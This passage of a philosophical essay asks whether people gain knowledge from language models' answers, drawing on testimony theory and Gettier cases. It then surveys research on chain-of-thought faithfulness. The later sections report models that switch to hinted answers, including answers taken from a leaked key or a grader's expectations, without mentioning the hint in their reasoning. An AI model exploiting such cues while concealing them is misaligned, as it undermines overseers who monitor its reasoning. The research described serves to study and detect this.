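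In another of Lackey's cases, the speaker believes what she says but isn't justified in believing it. A reliable eye doctor tells Persia that his drops will make her vision untrustworthy for three hours. He is mistaken, but she has no reason to think so. She trusts her eyes anyway, sees a badger in the car park and later tells her friend Fred. The doctor's warning defeats Persia's justification, but Fred hasn't heard the warning and has good reason to trust her. He seems to know about the badger even though she doesn't. So if a model lacks belief, justification or both, it doesn't immediately follow that its readers can't gain knowledge from it.

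A defender of the principle can adopt a weaker version, which requires only that the first person in the chain knows. Stella's pupils meet this requirement because biologists know about evolution. The woman in Knoxville meets it if the model took its answer from a forecaster's bulletin, but not if the model worked out the cause of the haze from raw measurements that no person had interpreted.

Baggio's *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* offers a case of this second sort. HealthBot-X is an imaginary medical AI with no beliefs. Tom has suffered for over five years from muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis that no expert can explain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into HealthBot-X, which finds patterns the doctors missed, suggests that he might have a rare disorder called stiff-person syndrome, and recommends an antibody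 test. The doctors form beliefs about his condition from this output, confirm the diagnosis and treat him successfully. Baggio argues that HealthBot-X has the same role as Stella, and that in both cases testimony creates knowledge or understanding that the source never had.

One objection is that Stella and HealthBot-X only pass information along, and that the children really learn from the textbook and the doctors from the antibody test. Baggio borrows two replies from Lackey. First, the textbook would still be a good source even if its author were a creationist too. Second, everybody would credit Stella with teaching the children about evolution if she believed in it, so denying her the credit just because she doesn't begs the question. For the medical case, Baggio adds that data are useless until someone or something interprets them. A laboratory technician who distrusts modern medicine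 but reads the results correctly can still inform a doctor. Tom's doctors also wouldn't have thought of the antibody test without HealthBot-X. Baggio holds that they gained a first level of understanding from its output alone, and a further level when the results came back.

These replies work better for Stella than for HealthBot-X. The children learn about evolution from one lesson, without checking anything. The doctors learn from HealthBot-X that Tom *might* have the disorder, and careful doctors would order the test because they did not yet know whether he had it. The case shows that a machine without beliefs can prompt people to take steps that lead to knowledge, which few would deny.

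Baggio's real example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is more convincing. AlphaFold predicted the structures of proteins that biologists had been unable to work out, so the predictions could not have come from someone who already knew the structures. If a biologist believes a correct prediction because tests have shown that AlphaFold is accurate, it would be odd to say that she can't know the structure until someone confirms it in a laboratory.

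Defenders of the principle could accept this too by saying that she is reading an instrument. People gain knowledge from thermometers, which know nothing, and nobody thinks this refutes a principle about testimony. Reductionists can say something similar about every case, because they think a hearer always relies partly on her own reasons for trusting the speaker's word. Baggio acknowledges that this makes it difficult to apply the principle to reductionism at all. So even if the principle is true, it prevents the woman from knowing about the haze only if a model's answer is testimony and she can't learn from it in any other way.

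### Is a model's answer testimony?

In 2015 the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker classed automated train announcements as "fake testimony", because they sound like a person making statements but are not. She has since extended the label to Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT, according to a notice for her May 2023 talk from the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023). Calling something fake testimony does not necessarily mean that people can't learn from it. In the 2015 paper, she allowed that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated may have as good a basis as before for believing what it announces.

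Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, notes that most theorists expect someone who testifies to have intentions, to be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and to be capable of being trusted, not merely relied on. Models seem to meet none of these conditions. But unlike thermometers, they produce sentences, which can be true or false, and not just readings. Freiman therefore proposes a category separate from testimony, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs acquired from a non-human source through ordinary language.

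*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) defines "AI-testimony" as output that expresses a claim, is generated by an AI with no person directly involved, and feels to the user much like hearing from a person. A chatbot that looks up how many vaccine doses have been given and composes a reply meets this definition. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads does not, because no AI generated the sentence. A phone reading out a text message from Freiman's brother is also excluded, because the brother is the one testifying.

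This definition is much too generous as an account of knowledge. According to Freiman, someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if these three conditions hold and the claim is true. That would give the woman knowledge of the haze even if her app had picked "Canadian smoke" at random from a list. The definition can be used to identify AI-testimony, but explaining when people learn from it requires a further condition, such as reliability or good reasons for trust. Iizuka similarly complains that technology-based beliefs were introduced without any conditions for when they are justified.

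Baggio would rather widen the concept of testimony than invent a new one. Several philosophers already deny that testimony requires intentions or trust, so the main obstacle is that nobody can hold a model to account. Baggio replies that we can assess a thing without blaming it. A cardiologist can assess whether a heart pumps blood, and whether it does so reliably under normal conditions. People can likewise judge whether HealthBot-X gives accurate medical information, as its designers intended. This shows that a model can do its job well or badly, but so can a thermometer, so it is doubtful that this is enough for testimony. Baggio also has to rely on the fact that models produce information in a form that people can simply believe.

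Iizuka asks how the reader takes the output, rather than what kind of thing produced it. A reader who takes a sentence at face value treats its source as a testifier, while one who uses the sentence as a clue to something else treats the source as an instrument, even if the source is a person. For example, if you always set your clock ten minutes fast and it shows 1:55, you conclude that it is 1:45. Iizuka uses ChatGPT in the same way to translate philosophy into Japanese. It often chose the wrong word for "defeat", such as one meaning to lose a lawsuit, but the mistakes formed patterns that Iizuka could learn to correct.

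A source used this way can be wrong, as long as its errors are stable and the reader knows how to interpret them. Suppose the woman has noticed that her app names Canadian wildfires whenever there is smoke, including the week when the fires were in Georgia. When she reads "smoke from Canadian wildfires", she can reasonably conclude that the haze is smoke while leaving open whether it came from Canada. This gives her a justified belief about the haze that differs from the app's claim. But most people who ask a chatbot a question take the answer at face value, and Iizuka thinks that in those cases the chatbot's accuracy and their ability to filter its answers matter in the usual way.

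Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that what chatbots produce is literally meaningless, and that people learn from it roughly as they learn from fiction. A speaker at a conference at UC Irvine (2026) described models of AI as an external instrument, an agent in its own right, an extension of the user and part of a group, and suggested that different models may suit different technologies. The woman's knowledge of the haze probably doesn't depend on which of these labels philosophers choose.

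### Who answers for the claim?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's outputs don't give anyone a reason for belief until a person vouches for them. They start from the common view that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim. In their view, a machine can't take on that commitment, so it can't assert anything. But the people who might vouch for a model often can't check its answers or explain how it reached them. Sparrow and Flenady call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap", the worry that when a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

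Sparrow and Flenady draw a comparison with a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot isn't making a judgement, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Even so, Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is in front of it, as she could from a light sensor.

That concession gives a reader most of what they need. If the woman knows the app's test score on haze, she can reason from its output to the cause, whether or not the output counts as an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady would add that responsibility for the conclusion then lies with her, or with whoever told her about the record. They don't require this person to understand how the model works. It may be enough that someone with a history of sound judgement has watched it perform reliably. An air-quality scientist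 who had tested the app could vouch for it on haze. Many chatbots instead carry notices that they can make mistakes, which is closer to disclaiming reliability than vouching for it.

So the testimony gap is mainly a gap in accountability. It would also leave a reader without justification for believing the model if she knew nothing about its record and nobody trustworthy had vouched for it, but a reductionist would say the same about believing a human stranger.

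### The charge of indifference to truth

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a different accusation in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is Bullshit". They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who said that a liar cares what the truth is, because he wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT produces at least a mild form of bullshit, because its makers designed it to write text that looks human, without any concern for truth. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* argues that a model naming the capital of Canada is only predicting likely next words, so there is "nothing there to do the caring" even when its answer is right.

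Saying that a model only predicts words is another example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Developers now train reasoning models heavily on whether their answers are correct. That training can make true answers more likely than false ones even if it doesn't give the model any concern for truth.

More importantly, a source can be indifferent to truth and still be a good source, as a thermometer is. We avoid human bullshitters because concern for truth is usually what keeps a person's statements accurate. A thermometer is accurate because mercury expands predictably as it warms. So the charge of indifference leaves open whether something else keeps a model's answers accurate, and how well, on the subject the reader is asking about. The Kent page itself treats it as an open question whether people can learn from such output.

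The charge is partly right, because taking models at face value is dangerous. People who are guessing often hesitate or look embarrassed, and listeners use these signs to decide what to believe. A model can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. Readers therefore have good reason to rely less on a model's tone and more on its track record, but not to conclude that nobody can learn anything from it.

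### What the four steps contribute

For a reductionist, the model's four steps about the haze are four more claims from the same source. They can't by themselves give her the positive reasons she needs, just as the stranger at the bus stop couldn't prove himself reliable by talking for longer. But they can lead her to such reasons. She can check whether air monitors in Tennessee are recording high levels of fine particles more easily than she can check where the haze came from. If she looks at a monitor and the step is correct, she has some evidence of the model's reliability on this occasion that doesn't depend on the model's own claims. The evidence is modest, because a brush fire in the next county would also raise the readings.

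An anti-reductionist who extends default trust to models will say that she could have believed the answer without any steps. For her, the steps matter mostly because they can remove or create defeaters. Suppose she doubts that the model could have any information about today's sky because she has read that its training ended months ago. If the explanation links to this morning's satellite image and she opens it, that doubt disappears. If it cites an image from last June, she gains a reason to doubt an answer she might otherwise have been entitled to believe. The effect of a step she doesn't check is harder to assess, since a reference to an image that doesn't exist might reassure her just as much.

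On the assurance view, the steps don't fill the gap. When a friend gives you his reasons for thinking that the haze is smoke, he takes responsibility for the reasons as well as the conclusion. A model can write "I am confident of this, and here is why". People use those words to take responsibility, but a model's writing them doesn't make anyone responsible. If a company or a scientist has vouched for the model's answers, they were answerable before it wrote any steps. If nobody has, the woman now has five claims instead of one, and still has nobody to complain to if they are false.

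## Is a true answer with an invented explanation only luckily true?

Suppose the model's answer and its four steps are all true. Kallay and Gehrman's argument in VentureBeat implies that the woman in Knoxville still doesn't know what is causing the haze, because she is right only by luck. They compare people who rely on models to the travellers in an example from Dharmottara, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist philosopher. The travellers are looking for water on a hot day and think they see some ahead. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. They correctly believed that there was water there, but they didn't know it.

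Kallay and Gehrman don't number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A true belief is knowledge only if it has a justification and isn't true merely by luck.
2. Language models don't reason. They continue patterns that they have picked up from human writing.
3. So even if an answer is true, and good evidence for it exists somewhere in the training text, that evidence "played no role" in producing the answer.
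4. A reader who believes the answer is therefore like the travellers, and doesn't know it.
5. If she asks the model to justify the answer, it continues a pattern again and produces something that only resembles a justification.
6. So asking for an explanation doesn't give her knowledge either.

The first three steps are about knowledge in general and about the model. The reader first appears in step 4, and whether she should be included there depends on what is wrong with the travellers' belief.

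### Justified, true and still not knowledge

Cases like the mirage are called Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In his first example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good reasons for it, but it isn't knowledge.

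Gettier assumed that people can be justified in believing something false, and that if they are, they are also justified in believing what they correctly deduce from it. Smith is therefore justified in believing his conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, such cases combine good but fallible support with odd luck that makes the belief true.

A reader in a Gettier case has a justification and lacks only knowledge. Kallay and Gehrman call what a model produces a "Gettier justification" but then conclude that it is no justification at all. They would need a different argument to show that the reader has no justification.

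The comparison is also inexact. The water under the rock makes the travellers' belief true, whereas the hidden thing in Kallay and Gehrman's version is evidence somewhere in the training text. An answer that has lost its connection to good evidence is more like the belief of the neighbour who blames Canada for everything. He doesn't base his belief on good evidence, which can happen without a mirage or any other strange coincidence.

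According to Krasser (1995), in *Dharmottara's Theory of Knowledge in His Laghuprāmānyapariksa*, Dharmottara held that valid cognition is reliable and leads a person to obtain the object it indicated. The travellers do obtain water, but the mirage presumably fails this test because it didn't indicate the water under the rock. On this theory, getting what one wanted, whether water or a true answer, isn't enough for valid cognition.

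### Does she rely on something false?

An early explanation of Gettier cases was that the person reasons from a falsehood, as Smith does when he assumes that Jones will get the job. This doesn't cover every case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, James sees a robot in a field that looks exactly like a dog. A real dog is standing a few feet away, out of his sight. James is right that there is a dog in the field, but he seems to believe it just from looking, without inferring it from anything.

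A false premise doesn't always prevent knowledge, either. The philosopher Ted Warfield describes a man who looks at his expensive watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that he isn't late for his seven o'clock meeting. The time is actually 2:56, so his premise is false, but he surely knows he isn't late. In another of Warfield's cases, a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats during the count.

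Martin Montminy replies in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* that the man with the watch knows his conclusion despite the false premise, not because of it. The watch also supports weaker claims that are true, such as that the time is within 17 minutes of three o'clock, and any of these would be enough to support his conclusion. Whoever is right, the man has enough support for his conclusion without the false premise, and Smith doesn't.

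The same test applies to the haze example. If the model's fourth step overstates the reading on a Knoxville air monitor by a few points, the mistake is harmless, like the watch's two-minute error. But if the satellite image in the third step convinced her, and that image doesn't exist, her belief is only luckily true, like Smith's.

She might also falsely believe that the model worked through those four steps to reach its answer. Whether this matters depends on why she trusts the app. If she trusts it because of its excellent record on hazy days, she could still rely on that record after learning that the explanation was invented. But if she trusts it because she thinks it examined this morning's image, an invented explanation takes away her reason.

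### Could the answer easily have been false?

Another diagnosis is that the belief is true but could easily have been false. In Bertrand Russell's example, a person looks at a clock at noon and concludes that it is twelve, but the clock stopped at midnight. She is right, but she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes earlier or later. Philosophers call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false, and many think that only safe beliefs are knowledge.

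Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard disagree about how much error the safety condition allows. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any similar situation. Pritchard allows a little, but only in situations that are not extremely similar to the actual one. All three ask what would have happened if the person had formed the belief in the same way.

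A model that attributes summer haze in Tennessee to Canadian wildfires whenever it is asked works like a stopped clock. Its answer is right today, but it will give the same answer tomorrow, when the haze is ordinary humidity. Someone in Tennessee who believes the answer today has a true belief, but not a safe one, because trusting the model could easily have led her to a false belief.

Models needn't work like this, though, which raises the most serious objection to Kallay and Gehrman's argument. Suppose that rewarding right answers in training has produced a model that answers "Canadian smoke", "a brush fire" or "humidity" depending on which is the actual cause. The model may invent an explanation when asked why it gave its answer, but the answer is still not correct by accident.

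Suppose that mirages in a certain desert form only above buried water, so travellers who walk towards them always find water. One might hesitate to say that newcomers know the water is there, because they mistakenly think they can see it. But a local guide who has learned the pattern can see a mirage and know that there is water below. Similarly, a reader who knows that a model reliably answers questions like hers correctly can know that its answer is true, even if its explanation of how it reached that answer is invented.

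How a method does on similar questions matters even more in mathematics. Three times seven couldn't have been anything but 21, so a belief that it is 21 couldn't have been false, even if someone reached it by rolling dice. Pritchard therefore also requires that the same method not easily lead to a false belief about something else. For a model, that means checking whether it gets other multiplications right.

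Pritchard himself doesn't think this makes models trustworthy. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that they are reliable, meaning that their answers are very probably true, but argues that they are unsafe, so trusting them doesn't give us knowledge. He compares them to a parachute that no one should trust even though it opens 99% of the time, because a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump.

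The distinction is a good one, and two hypothetical models show how it could apply. Each answers 1,000 questions and gets about 920 right. The first always gives the same answer to the same question, so it gets the same 920 or so right every time. The second has a 92% chance of being right each time it answers any question. The models are equally reliable, but every true answer from the second could easily have been false. Asking each question ten times would reveal the difference, because the second model would get about 57% of the questions wrong at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰), while the first would never change its answer.

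Real models probably behave like the first on some questions and like the second on others. They will name the capital of France correctly however often people ask, but may give several dates for the fire at a village mill. That makes it hard to accept Pritchard's verdict on generative AI as a whole. Consistency isn't sufficient for safety, since the model that always answers that Canada is to blame is consistent, so testers also have to try days when the right answer is something else.

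Models sometimes succeed but explain why wrongly. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a model choose settings for a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, and explain each choice. About 72% of the choices succeeded, but only 41% of the explanations were right, judging by whether the measurements changed as the model had predicted. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in these scores at 10 to 15 points. For one program, the model proposed a change to reduce how often the processor had to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of those fetches hardly changed.

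Chacón Sartori calls this epistemic luck, but also suggests that the choices succeed because the training text contains sound rules of thumb. If so, "luck" seems the wrong word. A cook may salt the pasta water because she thinks it will boil sooner. She is wrong about that, but the salt reliably makes her pasta taste better, so others can copy her method with good results as long as they don't rely on her explanation.

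### Is the answer connected to the fact?

The water under the rock had nothing to do with the travellers' belief, since they would have believed the same thing if the ground had been dry. This suggests that knowledge requires the fact to be among the causes of the belief, though that isn't enough. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, which are fronts that look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. The barn causes his belief, yet most philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn. Still, a missing causal connection is a natural explanation of what goes wrong in the desert, and Kallay and Gehrman make the same complaint about models in step 3.

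Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested something close to that step. They gave each of two fairly small models 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents from the training text had raised or lowered the probability of the model's reply. Measuring this exactly would require retraining the model without each document, which would take far too much computation, so they used a mathematical approximation.

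For each question, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. On the factual questions, they found it 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text, so the rest may have contained other relevant documents. On the mathematical questions, they almost never found the answer in the influential documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. Instead, these documents often showed how to do that kind of calculation. A document that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others in the same way.

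So documents that contain the answer, or a method for reaching it, often play a role. Kallay and Gehrman could reply that a page giving the height of Everest is only a report, and that the real evidence, the surveyors' measurements, played no role. But most people who know the height of Everest learned it from such a report. If the model learned the figure from writers who copied it from the surveyors, someone who reads the model's answer is connected to the mountain in much the same way as someone who reads an encyclopedia.

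This doesn't help with today's haze. Text written months ago doesn't depend on this morning's smoke, so a model that looks nothing up can at best reflect the fact that summer haze in Tennessee often comes from Canada. The mirage is a fair comparison for that model. If an app fetches this morning's forecast before answering, its answer is connected to today's smoke, even if the app then explains poorly why it gave that answer.

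### Whose belief has to rest on the reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes the main accounts.

On causal accounts, a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. It is hard to explain what counts as the right way. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't his reason for it.

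On "doxastic" accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the person has a suitable belief that the reason is a good one. These accounts have trouble with the example of Ezekiel, whose cult leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but his other beliefs don't suddenly become based on his belief in God. Keith Korcz combines the causal and doxastic approaches, so that either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason is enough.

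Philosophers disagree about Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has apparently committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes him innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He later finds a complicated argument that proves it, but the crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could never have convinced him, and he believes it only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the argument still gives the lawyer knowledge. Goldman thought it obvious that a man who believes something solely because of the cards doesn't know it.

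A model that reaches an answer by some shortcut and then writes a good argument for it resembles this lawyer. On a causal account, an explanation it writes afterwards can't be the basis for its original answer. On a doxastic account, the argument can be the basis only if the model believes that it supports the answer, and whether models believe anything is in dispute. Chacón Sartori concludes that models' outputs lack proper basing. The compiler results support a weaker conclusion, that the quality of a model's explanations often doesn't match its success at the task.

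But a juror could follow the lawyer's argument and be convinced by it without ever hearing about the cards. She would then believe that the client is innocent because of a sound argument, and Lehrer and Goldman could both accept that she knows it. Someone reading a model's explanation can be in the same position, because the reader's belief can rest on the stated reasons even if the model's answer did not.

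### Do models do any reasoning?

Kallay and Gehrman's second step, that models don't reason, fits some answers better than others. A model asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true can say yes at once. It has almost certainly not worked through the proof, which is over a hundred pages long. Its answer more likely reflects the many documents that call the theorem proven, and training that has made it favour the sorts of source that tend to be right. Any argument it offers afterwards didn't produce the answer. Most people who know the theorem is true haven't worked through the proof either. An answer that combines what many good sources have written isn't true by luck, even though nobody has weighed the evidence afresh.

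One of Ruis and colleagues' questions asked for (7 − 4) × 7, step by step. The model wrote that 7 − 4 = 3 and then that 3 × 7 = 21. The 3 was part of its input when it wrote the second line, so the first step could affect the answer.

Kallay and Gehrman described chatbots that mostly answered straight away. Reasoning models have since become common. Developers reward them for right final answers, which favours chains of thought that help to produce such answers. These models also solve problems whose solutions no document contained, as one did with the unit distance problem, so recall can't fully explain their right answers.

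Some philosophers still hold that none of this is reasoning. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that models only appear to reason abductively, from observations to their best explanation, and that this appearance comes from training on human text that contains such reasoning. Pritchard likewise regards models as effective mimics of human thought. But students also learn to reason partly by imitating worked examples, so learning from human reasoning doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning.

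A reader can test whether the steps produced the answer without deciding what counts as "reasoning". In Kevin McCain's version of the causal account of basing, one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Researchers can't easily remove the lawyer's faith in the cards, but they can delete a step from a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, or replace the 3 with a 4 and see whether the answer becomes 28.

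## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Researchers have made thousands of edits like that one, and the model often gives the same answer as before. The model may still have used its chain of thought, because it could have corrected the error and carried on, as a student might when she finds a wrong sum in her notes.

An explanation can be unfaithful by naming factors that played no part in producing the answer, or by leaving out factors that did. Readers can't detect either fault from the text alone, so researchers change the question or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

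### Planting a hint

The hint test checks whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. She asks again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the professor's opinion probably caused the switch. The model passes if its chain of thought gives that opinion as a reason for choosing C, and fails if it defends C purely on the merits.

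Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the next question too, and wrote detailed arguments for it even when it was wrong. The pattern never appeared in their written reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Both models are now several generations old, and neither was a reasoning model.

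In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the test on reasoning models. It mattered whether these models' chains of thought were complete, because safety researchers had been reading them for things that models leave out of their answers, such as signs of deception (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they disclosed this in their chains less than 2% of the time.

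Those two models are also out of date. Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, and the numbers show how the test works:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, which gave 5,976 answers.
2. Each model answered the same questions again with each of five written hints, all pointing to a wrong option. This gave 29,880 answers.
3. In 10,276 cases, or 34%, the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one.
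4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read those 10,276 chains and judged whether each one relied on the hint to reach its answer. It said yes for 7,161, or 69.7%.

The other 3,115 chains defended an answer without disclosing what had apparently changed it. (Young also used a sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, but left it out of this count because it added no text for a chain to mention.)

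Young also scored the chains in a second way. A program passed any chain that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and three other models voted on the rest. This method sometimes gave very different results from the first.

| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Passed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Passed by phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
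| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A chain that mentions the professor but argues for C on other grounds passes only if a mention is enough, so figures from studies that use different methods are hard to compare. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judge and model updates may all have contributed.

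The rate also varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. None of the 12 models is a current flagship from a leading American company. Those companies withhold the raw chain, so outsiders who test newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, can only look for the hint in a summary. These models still sometimes switch to wrong hinted answers, and the GPT-5.6 summaries rarely mention the hint. The hint may be missing from the chain itself, or the summary may have left it out.

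Someone who reads only a model's visible answer will often miss an influence that she could have found in the chain. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chains and visible answers for words related to the hints. Of 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer, 55.4% had such words only in the chain, 32.4% in both and 11.8% in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its chains but in none of its 819 visible answers. The search was crude, because words like "source" and "evaluation" can appear for unrelated reasons.

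The usual hint test also ignores cases in which a model keeps its correct answer despite a misleading cue. Meek and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, where models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases. Many of those chains of thought didn't mention the cue either, but that omission is less serious because a cue that didn't change the answer may have had no influence worth reporting.

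### What a missing hint leaves open

A model that fails the hint test has left out something that affected its answer, but the reasons it did give may still be true and may have helped produce the answer. Suppose a man's mother-in-law recommends a car. He looks for arguments in its favour, finds that it uses very little fuel, and buys it for that reason. If he tells a friend only about the fuel, he has left out the recommendation that got him interested, but he has given a real reason for buying the car.

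Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether something similar happens in language models. They collected chains that failed to mention a hint and measured whether those chains still moved the model towards the hinted answer. Let *x* be the plain question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the chain the model wrote for the plain question and *c*ₕ the chain it wrote for the hinted one. If *p* is the probability that the model then gives to the hinted answer, there are two effects to measure, each averaged over many questions:

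- direct effect of the hint = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect, through the chain = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the model gives option C a probability of 10% after reading the plain question and the chain it originally wrote for that question. Adding the professor's opinion while keeping that chain raises the probability to 25%, so the direct effect is 15 points. The researcher then removes the opinion and swaps in the chain that the model wrote when the opinion was included. If C now gets 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. That chain never mentions the professor, but its arguments have moved the model towards the professor's choice.

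With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models they tested (3 to 8 billion parameters), on all three sets of questions. The results for two larger models were mixed. With some hints, the chain of thought from the reasoning model Qwen3-32B made the hinted answer less likely.

So a chain that omits a hint can still help produce the answer. This is only partly reassuring, because even if the arguments in the chain helped lead the model to C, a reader can't see that it might have written equally good arguments for D if the professor had preferred D.

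Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions come from brevity. They had the models answer each question many times and counted how often at least one chain mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one small model reached almost 90% within 16 attempts, though the others stayed below 50%. But if each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A reader normally sees one chain, so she would have only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned. With less obvious hints, such as black squares marking the right answer, more attempts hardly raised the small models' rates.

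The automatic judge in this study was poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

### Editing the chain

Other tests change the chain itself. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them. If a model gives the same answer after reading only half its chain, it may not have needed the other half, and if it gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, it may not have relied on that step. Rewording the chain tests whether the model was using something other than its plain meaning, such as a code hidden in the choice of words. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found the chain's influence on the answer varied greatly from task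 to task.

A more drastic edit replaces the whole chain with dots. Quanta Magazine describes work from 2024 in which strings of dots, called filler tokens, could serve in place of a readable chain. The dots can help because every extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers. Barez and colleagues note that the benefit appeared particularly in models with special training. A chain can therefore be useful without being meaningful, but this doesn't show that ordinary chains work like dots. Chains that had failed the hint test contributed more than extra computation. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced them with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 72% in one test of a larger model.

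Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked when an inserted mistake changes the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They might change a 2 to a 7 or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The model could then reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake, point out the mistake and correct it, or follow the mistake to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of corrupted chains that led to a wrong answer.

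| Type of question | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma got 86.5% of the school mathematics questions right to begin with, but only 57.9% of the hard reasoning questions. Jia and Mu conclude that the chain matters more as a task gets harder for the model. Because they had used different kinds of mistake on different subjects, they also compared the effect of changing a number on easy and hard arithmetic. The change led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school problems and 64.5% on long calculations. Among academic knowledge questions, which all had the same format, this share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions about global facts.

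This makes sense if the model can do the easy sums in a single pass. A wrong figure in the chain then does little harm, because the model can work out the right one again from the question. A wrong figure does more harm in a long calculation, where the model needs the earlier results it has written down.

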